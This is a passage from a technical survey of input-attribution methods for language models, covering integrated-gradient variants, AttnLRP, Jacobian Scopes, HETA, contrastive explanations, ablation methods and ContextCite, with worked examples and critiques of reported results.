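SIG did best on comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations, but its completeness property suggests a simpler explanation than a better path. For each word $i$, the scores of its coordinates $j$ satisfy

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

where $\bar{x}^i$ is the sentence with word $i$ masked. The right-hand side is just the effect of masking that word. Enguehard then divides all the scores in a sentence by the same number, which doesn't change their order. So apart from numerical error, SIG ranks words exactly as leave-one-out with a mask token would. Leave-one-out needs one forward pass per word, while SIG with 50 steps needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes per word. Scoring 2,000 long reviews took about five days for BERT on one graphics card. Since the tests also mask words, part of SIG's lead may come from the circularity that Ju and colleagues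 described.

### What carries over to text generation

Nearly all of these results come from classifiers in the BERT family, mostly sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested a BERT model that picks out the start and end of an answer in a passage. The gains there were small, with comprehensiveness for the start token rising from 0.732 with integrated gradients to 0.742.

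A typical chatbot can't use the mask baseline, the repair that helped most, because autoregressive models have no mask token. For GPT-style models, Enguehard suggests the padding token as the baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or a zero vector. These suggestions bring back the original problem, and neither paper tested them. Moving one token at a time works without a mask token, but a 10,000-token prompt with 10 steps per token would take 100,000 forward and backward passes. The path through near-words could also be built for any vocabulary, though its benefit on classifiers disappeared once the baseline was better.

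Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that autoregressive models lack a baseline because of how they are trained. They think the unnatural-text objection applies unless the model saw missing tokens in training. An autoregressive model sees none because it learns to predict the next token from intact text, whereas a model trained to fill in masked tokens has to learn to handle positions where the token is missing.

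They work at Guide Labs, a company that built such a model, Steerling-8B. During training, a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all of them, becomes a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. The influence of token $i$ on an output token $y$ is then the fall in the logit of $y$ when a mask replaces token $i$:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

This formula contains no gradient. A learned mask gives integrated gradients a better starting point, but the points between the mask's embedding and a word's embedding are still unlike the embeddings the model was trained on. Replacing the token outright avoids these intermediate points.

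The argument is convincing but limited, because a familiar baseline isn't necessarily the right one. A mask marks the position of a hidden word, and the model is trained to guess such words. If "York" is masked in "New York City", the model can probably restore it from its neighbors, so "York" would get a low score even if the answer depends on the city. The argument is also weaker when the sources are whole sentences.

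Someone explaining an existing autoregressive model can't change how it was trained. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work added masking during fine-tuning, but they expect this to give weaker guarantees. They report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

### AttnLRP: a modified gradient times input

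Another way to avoid saturation is to change the derivative. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes gradient times input in one backward pass, but replaces the ordinary derivative at certain steps inside the network. For $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the slope is 0, but the ratio of output to input, $F(x)/x$, is 0.5. Multiplying the input by this ratio instead of the slope gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients, without using a path.

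AttnLRP makes this replacement at each activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to individual numbers between its larger steps. It makes two other changes:

- **Normalization.** A transformer repeatedly rescales its internal numbers to a standard size. Doubling all the numbers that enter such a step leaves the result the same, so ordinary gradient times input adds up to zero there. AttnLRP treats the number that the step divides by as a constant, which lets the credit through.
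- **Multiplication.** Attention multiplies weights by the information at each position. For the product 3 × 4 = 12, gradient times input gives 12 to each factor, or 24 in total. AttnLRP halves the gradient, so each factor gets 6.

With these rules, the total credit stays roughly equal to the target's logit from layer to layer in the backward pass, although constants that the layers add can absorb some of it. Each token's final score is the dot product of its embedding with the modified gradient, so AttnLRP keeps the sign and takes about as much compute as the plain gradient. However, it needs a backward pass adapted to each model design. It also still involves a choice of baseline, because the ratio $F(x)/x$ measures each step's output relative to an input of zero, which makes zero the reference point throughout the network.

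Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than earlier methods on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral. The tests of the two newer methods below do not include AttnLRP, so they do not show how it ranks today.

### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient and its norm but change what they differentiate. The final list of numbers at the last position is called the hidden state, $y$. Multiplying it by a matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary token, gives the logits. For any direction $v$ in the space of hidden states, the influence of token $t$ is

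$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\lVert v^{\mathsf{T}} \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

One backward pass from the number $v^{\mathsf{T}}y$ gives this score for every token. The three "scopes" differ only in the choice of $v$.

Semantic Scope uses the target token's row of $W$ as $v$, so $v^{\mathsf{T}}y$ is the target's logit. This makes Semantic Scope the same as the gradient norm from the start of this section.

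Fisher Scope measures influence on the whole distribution over next tokens. One might try to differentiate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution has moved. But the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum at the actual input and its gradient there is zero for every token. Its curvature is not zero, and depends on the Fisher information matrix:

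$$\mathcal{F} = W^{\mathsf{T}}\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf{T}}\big)W$$

Here $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities. Fisher Scope sets $v$ to the leading eigenvector of $\mathcal{F}$, the direction in which a small change to the hidden state alters the distribution most. Computing $v$ from $W$ and $p$ does not require running the network again. This direction accounts for only 37% of the total sensitivity on average, but adding up to 255 more directions improved the results very little, and each required another backward pass.

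Temperature Scope differentiates the length of $y$. Lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor and sharpens the distribution, so this score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues recommend it for series of numbers. When Llama-3.2 continued a chaotic series, the highest scores went to earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one.

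They tested the scopes on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The two tasks were to predict the last word of a story passage and the last word of an English translation from German. They replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and averaged the fall in the log-probability of the correct token. For each of the 12 combinations of model and task, they compared the best scope with the better of two established methods, integrated gradients and their version of gradient times input. The scope did significantly better in 10 combinations, one comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

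Most of the margins are small, and the largest was 0.16. For Llama-3.2 1B on the story passages, the average fall was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random scores. Temperature Scope was best on the Qwen models and Fisher Scope on the Gemma models, so the count of 10 somewhat overstates how well a user who had to choose one scope in advance would do. Of the two older ways of collapsing the gradient, the plain norm did better in six combinations and the version scaled by the embedding did better in the other six.

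Replacing embeddings with zeros is open to the same objection as using a zero baseline, and Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding tokens. A scope then had the best average, or tied for it, in all 12 combinations, including the one where integrated gradients had done best before. For Gemma-3 1B, however, all the methods were within 0.02 of each other.

Fisher and Temperature Scopes don't use the target, yet they surprisingly did as well as or better than methods that do on a test of the target's own probability. Liu and colleagues infer that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are the same ones its likely predictions depend on. These scores would then be useful when many continuations are acceptable, as in a loose translation. But because they ignore the target, they can't explain why the model chose "21" over "27". They may have done well partly because the test contains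 few cases where the reason for one particular word differs from the reason for its close competitors.

The scopes take little compute. On a modest graphics card, the backward pass for a short translation took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. The backward pass was faster because it computes gradients only for the embeddings, not the model's parameters. Integrated gradients with 20 points took about 20 times as much computation.

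### HETA and second derivatives

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* starts from the same complaint about flat regions, but its remedy is to add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. The score of token $i$ combines three quantities:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the information that flows to the target's position through attention. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. $S_i$ and $I_i$ have equal weight in the tests. HETA therefore combines an attention method, a second-order gradient method and an ablation method. It doesn't use the first derivative, and since none of its parts can be negative, its scores don't show whether a token makes the target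 more or less likely.

The full table of second derivatives would have a row and a column for every number in every embedding, so it is far too large to store. HETA estimates what it needs from products of the table with random vectors, which extra backward-style passes can compute without building the table.

Second derivatives don't obviously solve the problem that motivates the method. One of the paper's examples is a function that equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. The function is flat around the input (0, 0), so its gradient and second derivatives are all zero there, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would lift the output to 0.1. Integrated gradients from the baseline (−1, −1) also gives zero, but this is defensible because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, which leaves no difference to explain. In the paper's smooth example, $\log(1 + e^x)$,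 the second derivative at $x = -5$ is 0.0066, about as small as the slope of 0.0067.

HETA's reported results are nevertheless far ahead of every competitor's. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA had a soft comprehensiveness of 10.3 on a test of long-range word associations, and the next best method had 2.05. The HETA experiments don't make Huang and Chan's correction for methods that give higher scores overall. Removing the attention term lowered the average over three datasets from 9.78 to 4.31, and using any one term alone lowered it to between 2.2 and 3.2.

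Another test puts a story passage before a science passage that contains the answer to a question. It takes the share of credit given to what GPT-4o and GPT-5 labeled as evidence and subtracts the share given to the story. The shares add up to 1, so the score can't be higher than 1. But the HETA paper reports 4.8 for GPT-J and scores above 2 for four of the other methods, so these numbers can't be the quantity the paper defines.

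The reported runtimes are also doubtful. For GPT-J, the paper gives the same runtime, 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, for inputs of 512 and 1,024 tokens. That is less than half a second per example on one A100 graphics card. Yet the masking term alone requires a separate forward pass for each token, and for a 512-token input those passes would take about five seconds even at the card's peak speed and with all possible reuse of earlier computation. A version that approximates the second derivatives and splits long inputs into overlapping windows reportedly cuts the runtime to 245 seconds and the peak memory from 53 to 32 gigabytes, while a score based on deleting tokens falls only from 0.61 to 0.58.

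## Contrastive explanations: why this token and not that one

The methods above mostly explain why one token's logit is high, without comparing it to an alternative. If a model continues "Amanda was respected by some" with "waitresses", the predicted word is a noun, is plural and refers to people. A non-contrastive explanation combines the evidence for all three properties.

A contrastive explanation describes why the model preferred the target to one particular alternative, the foil. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the sentence about Amanda to show how attribution depends on the foil. If the foil is "waitress", the credit should go to "some", but if it is "pictures", most of the credit should go to "respected". In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2 completed "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" contributed to the model's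 preference for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" contributed to its preference for "barking" over "walking".

The idea comes from research on how people explain events. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of that research, gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. The question may be why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door, and each version has a different answer. The survey also distinguishes a foil, which is a different outcome, from a counterfactual, which is a case without the supposed cause. Ablation tests a counterfactual and can be combined with a foil.

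### From logits to log-odds

To explain a preference for token $a$ over token $b$, one attributes the difference between their logits. This difference equals the log-odds of the two tokens, because both probabilities have the same softmax sum in the denominator and it cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = \log\frac{e^{z_a}/\sum_v e^{z_v}}{e^{z_b}/\sum_v e^{z_v}} = z_a - z_b$$

If the logit of $a$ is 1 higher than that of $b$, $a$ is about 2.7 times as likely as $b$, whatever the other tokens' logits are. A sentence that raises the logit of "Paris" but raises that of "Lyon" by more correctly gets a negative score in this contrast. The difference between the two log-probabilities equals the logit difference, so it doesn't matter here which of the two is used, although the choice can change the ranking for a single token.

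Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods to this quantity. Write $g^*_t$ for the gradient of $z_a - z_b$ with respect to the embedding $e_t$. The contrastive gradient norm is $\lVert g^*_t \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Contrastive gradient times input is $e_t \cdot g^*_t$. Contrastive erasure sets the token's embedding to zero and measures how far the logit difference falls:

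$$S_t = \big[z_a(x) - z_b(x)\big] - \big[z_a(x_{\setminus t}) - z_b(x_{\setminus t})\big]$$

Consider "The keys to the cabinet", where the grammatical continuation is "are" but the nearest noun is singular. Suppose gradient times input gives these made-up scores:

| Token | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| cabinet | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

A plain explanation of "are" scores "cabinet" almost as high as "keys", perhaps because any noun makes a verb more likely. The contrast removes this shared effect and shows that "cabinet" favors "is" over "are". If these scores accounted for the whole logit difference, the difference would be 1.0, making "are" about 2.7 times as likely as "is".

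Subtracting the two scores works for gradient times input because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and taking the dot product with the input preserves that difference. It also works for erasure, but not for gradient norms. If a token's gradient is (3, 0) for "are" and (0, 3) for "is", both L1 norms are 3 and subtracting them gives 0. But the gradient of the difference is (3, −3), which has an L1 norm of 6. One has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. Even then, the result has no sign, so it could not show that "cabinet" favors "is".

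A contrastive gradient takes one backward pass for each pair of target and foil. Erasure still needs a forward pass for every source, but each pass yields logits for the whole vocabulary, so extra foils require no additional passes.

### Early tests on grammar and on people

In 2022, Yin and Neubig tested the three methods on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping" can end with "themselves" but not with "herself", and the evidence for this is the word "teenagers". Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find such evidence, ranked the tokens of each sentence by score, and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence token. This average, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if an evidence token always ranks first.

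The benefit of adding a foil depended on how far the evidence was from the target. For GPT-2, a foil improved the result in all 21 comparisons where the evidence was on average about two or more tokens before the target, but in only 2 of 12 where it was usually the word just before. When GPT-2 had to choose "herself" after "Katherine can't help", the foil raised the score for gradient times input from 0.47 to 0.79. When it had to choose "mouse" over "mice" after "this", the foil lowered the same method's score from 0.98 to 0.51. Plain gradients do well in cases like the second because they tend to favor the word just before the target.

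Adding the foil made gradient times input worse in 8 of 11 grammatical tests on GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, although the method's average rose slightly. Erasure improved with the foil in 9 of 11 tests on both models. The evidence for contrast therefore looks stronger for erasure than for gradients.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 considered more likely. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Gradient times input raised their accuracy to 64.0% without a foil and 65.6% with one, and erasure raised it to 63.1% and 64.6%. The foil added only about 1.5 percentage points, a gain at the edge of statistical significance. For erasure, the foil changed the students' opinions more than their accuracy. They called plain erasure useful 47% of the time and contrastive erasure 65%. When GPT-2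 preferred the wrong word, the students did little better than chance, whichever explanation they saw.

In the third experiment, the researchers looked for foils that depend on the same evidence. For each common target word, they computed contrastive scores against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences, then grouped the foils with similar scores. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For "page", one group was mostly plural nouns such as "tabs" and "icons". For "black", one group contained colors and another contained nationalities and places. The groups often matched grammatical categories better than the words' embeddings did, which suggests that GPT-2 used similar context to rule out similar alternatives.

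A foil seems to matter much less when there are few possible outputs. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis et al., 2023) compared plain and contrastive scores for text classifiers. With two sentiment labels, and so only one possible foil, the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.99. With five medical professions as labels, human annotators marked four words on average when the question named a foil, instead of eight. But the plain and contrastive model explanations matched the annotators about equally well, with differences of at most 0.06 in overall agreement.

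### ALTI-Logit: a contrast built from layers

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) computes contrastive explanations without gradients. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a list of numbers kept at each position, so the target's logit is a sum of contributions from every layer's attention step and its feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The attention contribution splits further into one part for each earlier position.

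Those parts don't yet belong to input tokens, because by the middle layers each position holds a mixture of information from several tokens. Ferrando and colleagues estimate the proportions of this mixture and divide the credit accordingly. In their example, the second and third positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time" in some layer. The input token "upon" makes up half of what the second position holds and a quarter of the third, so it receives

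$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

ALTI-Logit sums an input token's contributions over layers to get its score for the predicted token, then subtracts its score for the foil to get the contrast. The token scores leave out the feed-forward contributions, so they don't add up to the full logit difference.

ALTI-Logit did best when the evidence was far away. In one set of tests, GPT-2 XL had to match a verb to a subject 8 to 16 tokens earlier, with a misleading noun like "cabinet" in between. ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.47 to 0.54 for the best of Yin and Neubig's three methods. But a simpler version that ignores the mixing scored higher than ALTI-Logit for nouns directly after "this" or "these", and the contrastive gradient norm scored higher for two other kinds of sentence.

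All these scores measure agreement with grammar, which is not quite the same as faithfulness to the model. Ferrando and colleagues left out two of the BLiMP sets because a model could infer the plural from "many" or "most" instead of from the noun. On those sets, a method that correctly credited "many" would have lost points. The same problem could affect other sentences, though less obviously.

They also found that the evidence tended to contribute less to the logit difference when the model preferred the ungrammatical word. This suggested that contrasts could help diagnose errors.

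### Diagnosing failures on benchmarks

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary benchmark failures. It uses AttnLRP, a modified form of gradient times input, to explain why small Qwen3 models preferred a wrong token to one that would have led to a correct answer.

For most failures, the researchers could not set up a contrastive question. The target had to be the earliest token at which the response went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked and corrected the majority choice. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative among the model's ten most likely tokens that would correct the response. If there was none, the researchers looked at a larger model's top ten, and then chose one by hand. They also required a logit difference above 1 between the target and the foil, because rounding alone can shift it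 by about 0.5.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Excluded for lack of a foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Working in simulated apps | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

On EvalPlus, another 43% dropped out because no error token could be identified. The proposals were also less precise than the method requires, since a contrast explains one exact position and a neighboring position may have quite different causes. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, at least two of the four models agreed within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, but on the exact token in only 56% to 74%.

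For usable failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, a heatmap of the input tokens was enough to explain most errors. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that a relevant token had too little influence. In one IFEval case, the user asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have had a strongly negative score, since it is evidence against the comma. It had one in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

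Irrelevant tokens sometimes had too much influence, especially on EvalPlus and GAIA2. One task was to list the even digits between $a$ and $b$, regardless of which was larger. The small model began the range with "a" instead of taking the minimum, and the heatmap attributed much of this choice to the "(a" in the function's first line. In a sample of 20 IFEval failures, 70% involved only underweighted relevant tokens, 5% only overweighted irrelevant ones, and 25% both.

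These labels depend on human judgment about which tokens should matter. Before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on the pattern in only 39% of IFEval cases. Afterward they agreed in 83% of cases, but they measured this only on EvalPlus. The number of cases is also unclear, because the rates in the table imply about 145 usable failures outside GAIA2, while an appendix described as covering all of them lists 57.

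A removal test gives better evidence that the high-scoring tokens influenced the model's output. In 60 failures, the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the error. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient method, which failed in 3% of cases. The researchers did not compare these results with masking random tokens, and a model that no longer preferred the error did not necessarily produce the right answer.

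When the heatmap was unclear, Tan and colleagues built an attribution graph, which traces credit through the positions in each layer. In one example, the model had finished repeating a request and should have continued with a pair of angle brackets, but it wrote "First" instead, with a logit difference of 5.25. In the graph, the bracket tokens in the prompt received more credit than the word "First" at layer 16, but less in several later layers. The graph shows which layers favored "First" but doesn't explain why they did.

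Many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then predicted 0 instead of 1 as the next digit (the correct value is about 1.415). The correct digit depends on a calculation, and Tan and colleagues think explaining such an error may require tracing individual neurons.

They also ran larger models on the smallest model's IFEval failures. The larger models usually preferred the right token, and the scores for the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all became more negative. Part of this shift is expected, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference, so their total must fall when the difference does. The instruction's score went from slightly positive or zero to clearly negative, which is more informative because the other parts could have accounted for the whole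 drop in the total.

### The start-of-sequence token

Many models begin every input with a special token that marks the start of the text. This token carries no content, but it can receive a large share of the attribution because of the attention sinks described earlier. *ADAG* (2026) excludes it because it received most of the attribution for neurons in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Tan and colleagues excluded it and other special tokens when they scaled their heatmaps, because a few very large scores would otherwise hide the differences between ordinary words. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) also leaves out punctuation and formatting markers.

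Some research supports treating this credit as noise. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attention to the first token limits how much information the other positions mix, making the model less sensitive to small changes in the text. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the heads in deeper layers that focused most on this token tended to be the ones the model needed least. But *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that also process images, cites recent work arguing that the first position stores global information that affects the output.

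Excluding the start token is harder to justify in a contrastive explanation. Any effect that raises the target and the foil equally cancels, so credit that remains on the start token should reflect a preference for one of them. In one of Tan and colleagues' mathematics cases, the graph attributed the error mainly to the start token and hardly at all to the reasoning in the prompt, which they interpret as a built-in bias toward the wrong answer. A heatmap without the start token would have hidden this, so it seems safer to leave the token out of the ranking but report its share.

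### When one foil or one token is not enough

Readers of a contrastive explanation need to know which foil it used. In a hiring example from *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), the reason for hiring one person rather than another may differ from the reason for hiring that person rather than leaving the job unfilled. If an explanation doesn't state its foil, readers may assume the wrong one.

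The choice of foil sometimes matters less. Tan and colleagues tried three more foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. The added foils were probably alternatives to the same mistake, whereas "waitress" and "pictures" test different properties of a word. Agreement across several plausible foils is a useful check, but there is no reason to expect it when the foils test different properties.

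Many failures also have no single token that caused them. A plan can go wrong through several small errors, and replacing one token may not fix it. The usable cases in the benchmark study are therefore a selected group, in which the model was often one token away from a better answer. Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting phrases or reasoning steps instead of single tokens.

In principle, one can contrast two complete responses by attributing the difference between their log-probabilities, which is still their log-odds. However, the softmax sums cancel only at the first token where the responses differ, because after that each response has its own context and therefore its own sums. Length can also affect the comparison, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities.

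*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) does not use probabilities, so its method works on models whose weights are not public. The method replaces short pieces of the prompt with text from another language model, collects the new responses, and scores how much each differs from the original. The score might measure whether the new response contradicts the original or is less helpful. The explanation is a slightly edited prompt whose response scores as different enough from the original. For example, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer a question about the worst part of its job, but gave an informative answer when the edited prompt asked about the most important part.

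The simplest search tries every piece, keeps the best edit, and repeats with the rest. For 100 pieces this could take 5,050 responses. CELL instead limits the number of responses and concentrates on the most promising edits. On 500 short prompts about moral questions, it found a contradictory response for 58% to 71% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 66% to 79% with the 70B version, depending on the size of the pieces. The edits typically changed a fifth to a third of the words.

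Responses to CELL's edited prompts contradicted the original response 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% when a model was simply asked to edit the prompt. CELL had an advantage because it could try many edits, while the alternative had one attempt. The contradiction score's baseline is also the original response compared with itself, not with a second response to the same prompt, so the score can't separate the effect of the edit from random variation between responses. And because CELL adds words as well as removing them, adding "most important" may have caused the change as much as removing "worst" did.

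*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies a similar idea to reward models, which score responses during training. It edits the preferred or the rejected response and checks whether the preference flips. This helps explain why a reward model scores one finished text above another, but not why a language model wrote either text.

Models can also state contrastive reasons themselves. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) had models choose one candidate and name a fact that a rival's profile lacked. This made it possible to add such a fact to a profile and compare its effect with that of an unrelated sentence of similar length. The results were mixed, and one positive finding was no longer statistically significant when one model, Mistral, was excluded.

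## Removing parts of the context and fitting a linear model

A gradient only estimates what a model would do without a source. Removing the source and running the model again is more direct. This requires only the probabilities the model assigns to chosen tokens, not its weights.

Leave-one-out, the simplest version, removes one source at a time and measures how much the log-probability of the original response falls. A drop of 0.69 means the response is half as likely without that source.

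Leave-one-out needs a forward pass for every source, and it doesn't measure the effect of removing two sources together. Removing a source can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

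### Two variants for single tokens

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, shorten the context from the left instead of cutting a hole in it. The model predicts the target from the last token alone, then from the last two, and so on up to about a thousand. If $p_c$ is the prediction from the last $c$ tokens, the score of the token $c$ places before the target is

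$$\Delta_c = D_{c-1} - D_c, \qquad D_c = \text{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_c)$$

$D_c$ measures how much information the shorter context loses, so a token scores highly if adding it brings the prediction much closer to the final one. In one passage, an owl swoops through a dining room and a later sentence says that a guest is "mortally afraid of birds". The prediction of "birds" changes sharply when the context grows long enough to include "owl".

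A high score means that a token adds information that the text after it doesn't already supply. If a name appears twice, the mention closer to the target tends to get the higher score, even if either mention would have been enough for the prediction. The method is efficient for explaining a whole document, since about $N$ passes cover every token of an $N$-token text at every context length. However, it requires a model that accepts text starting at an arbitrary point. That was reasonable for GPT-2 and GPT-J, which were trained on arbitrary chunks of text, but the method probably suits chat models less well, because shortening the context removes the system prompt first.

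Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, try to keep the text natural by replacing tokens instead of deleting them. Their method starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

1. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with the guesses of RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words.
2. Measure the fall in the target's probability, $\Delta p$.
3. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running total of each replaced token, and subtract the same amount from all the others.

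If the probability falls by 0.6, for example, each replaced token's score rises by 1.39. Some scores rise only because the token was replaced along with an important one, but this evens out over many draws. The loop stops when the model still ranks the target among its top three predictions after the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores have been replaced. A softmax then converts the scores into values that add up to 1.

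Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. When they averaged the results by task and by model, ReAGent beat seven other methods in 17 of 18 comparisons. But these comparisons used the "soft" tests that Huang and Chan later criticized, and they didn't include leave-one-out. Replacing words with RoBERTa's guesses didn't clearly make the scores more faithful than replacing them with random words, which gave higher soft comprehensiveness for all six models and higher soft sufficiency for four. The main benefit of RoBERTa was speed, as the loop took 108 to 364 steps on average instead of more than 3,000. That is still slow for prompts of about 35 to 50 tokens, which leave-one-out could score in one pass per token.

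Walker and Ewetz ran a more recent comparison on whole sentences. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for Llama 3 8B, then Qwen 3 8B.

| Method | Multi-step questions | Listing facts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one sentence, measure log-probability | 0.341 / 0.305 | 0.245 / 0.207 | 0.285 / 0.195 |
| Replace one sentence, measure KL divergence | 0.332 / 0.249 | 0.217 / 0.185 | 0.238 / 0.161 |
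| ReAGent | 0.358 / 0.307 | 0.234 / 0.209 | 0.277 / 0.202 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 / 0.395 | 0.299 / 0.210 | 0.429 / 0.204 |

Walker and Ewetz call the second method context length probing, but it takes only the KL divergence from that technique and doesn't shorten the context from the left. The second method did best in all six columns of results. ReAGent beat plain sentence replacement only twice, by about 0.01 each time. The first two methods had an advantage because they replace sentences with the same end-of-sequence tokens that the test uses.

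### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite removes many sources at once and works out afterward which of them mattered. It fits a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts how ablations change the language model's output. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw $m$ random subsets, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each subset, run the language model on the remaining context, the question and the unchanged response, and record the response's probability $p$.
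4. Convert each probability to a logit, $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A straight-line model can predict any number, so it fits a logit better than a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $g$ from the list of sentences kept.
6. Use the weight of each sentence as its attribution score.

The fit in step 5 uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights:

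$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g_j - b - w \cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

Here $v_j$ marks the sentences that subset $j$ keeps, as in the LDS formula. The term $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always use $\lambda = 0.01$.

The table shows a made-up context with two sources, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the fit uses all four subsets and no penalty.

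| Sources kept | Probability | Logit | Logit if A needs B | Linear fit to the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A only | 0.73 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| B only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −3 | −3 | −4 |

In the "Logit" column, adding A raises the logit by 4 whether or not B is present, and adding B always raises it by 3. A linear model with weights of 4 and 3 and a constant of −3 therefore predicts all four values exactly. B's weight of 3 means that removing B divides the odds of the response by about 20. The probabilities are not additive, since adding A raises the probability by 0.48 with B present and by 0.68 without it.

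Now suppose A contains a pronoun that makes sense only after B, so A alone is no better than an empty context. The logit for "A only" drops from 1 to −3, and the other three logits stay the same. A now adds 4 when B is present and nothing otherwise, while B adds 7 when A is present and 3 otherwise. The best linear fit averages these effects, giving A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 5. All four predictions are off by 1, and the weights don't show that A's effect depends on B.

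Despite this problem, the linear datamodeling score on these four subsets would be about 0.95, because the fit still ranks them almost correctly. Adding a weight for "A and B together" would fix the fit, but covering every pair of 98 sources would take 4,753 such weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to be least accurate when many sources repeat the same information, a case that Shapley methods treat differently. They suggest leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking how well the linear model predicts them.

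### Why 32 ablations can be enough for 98 sentences

The Antarctica example has 98 weights and a constant to estimate. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 ablations to determine them all, but ContextCite used 32. This works because only a few sentences affect the response, and the LASSO penalty sets most of the other weights to exactly zero.

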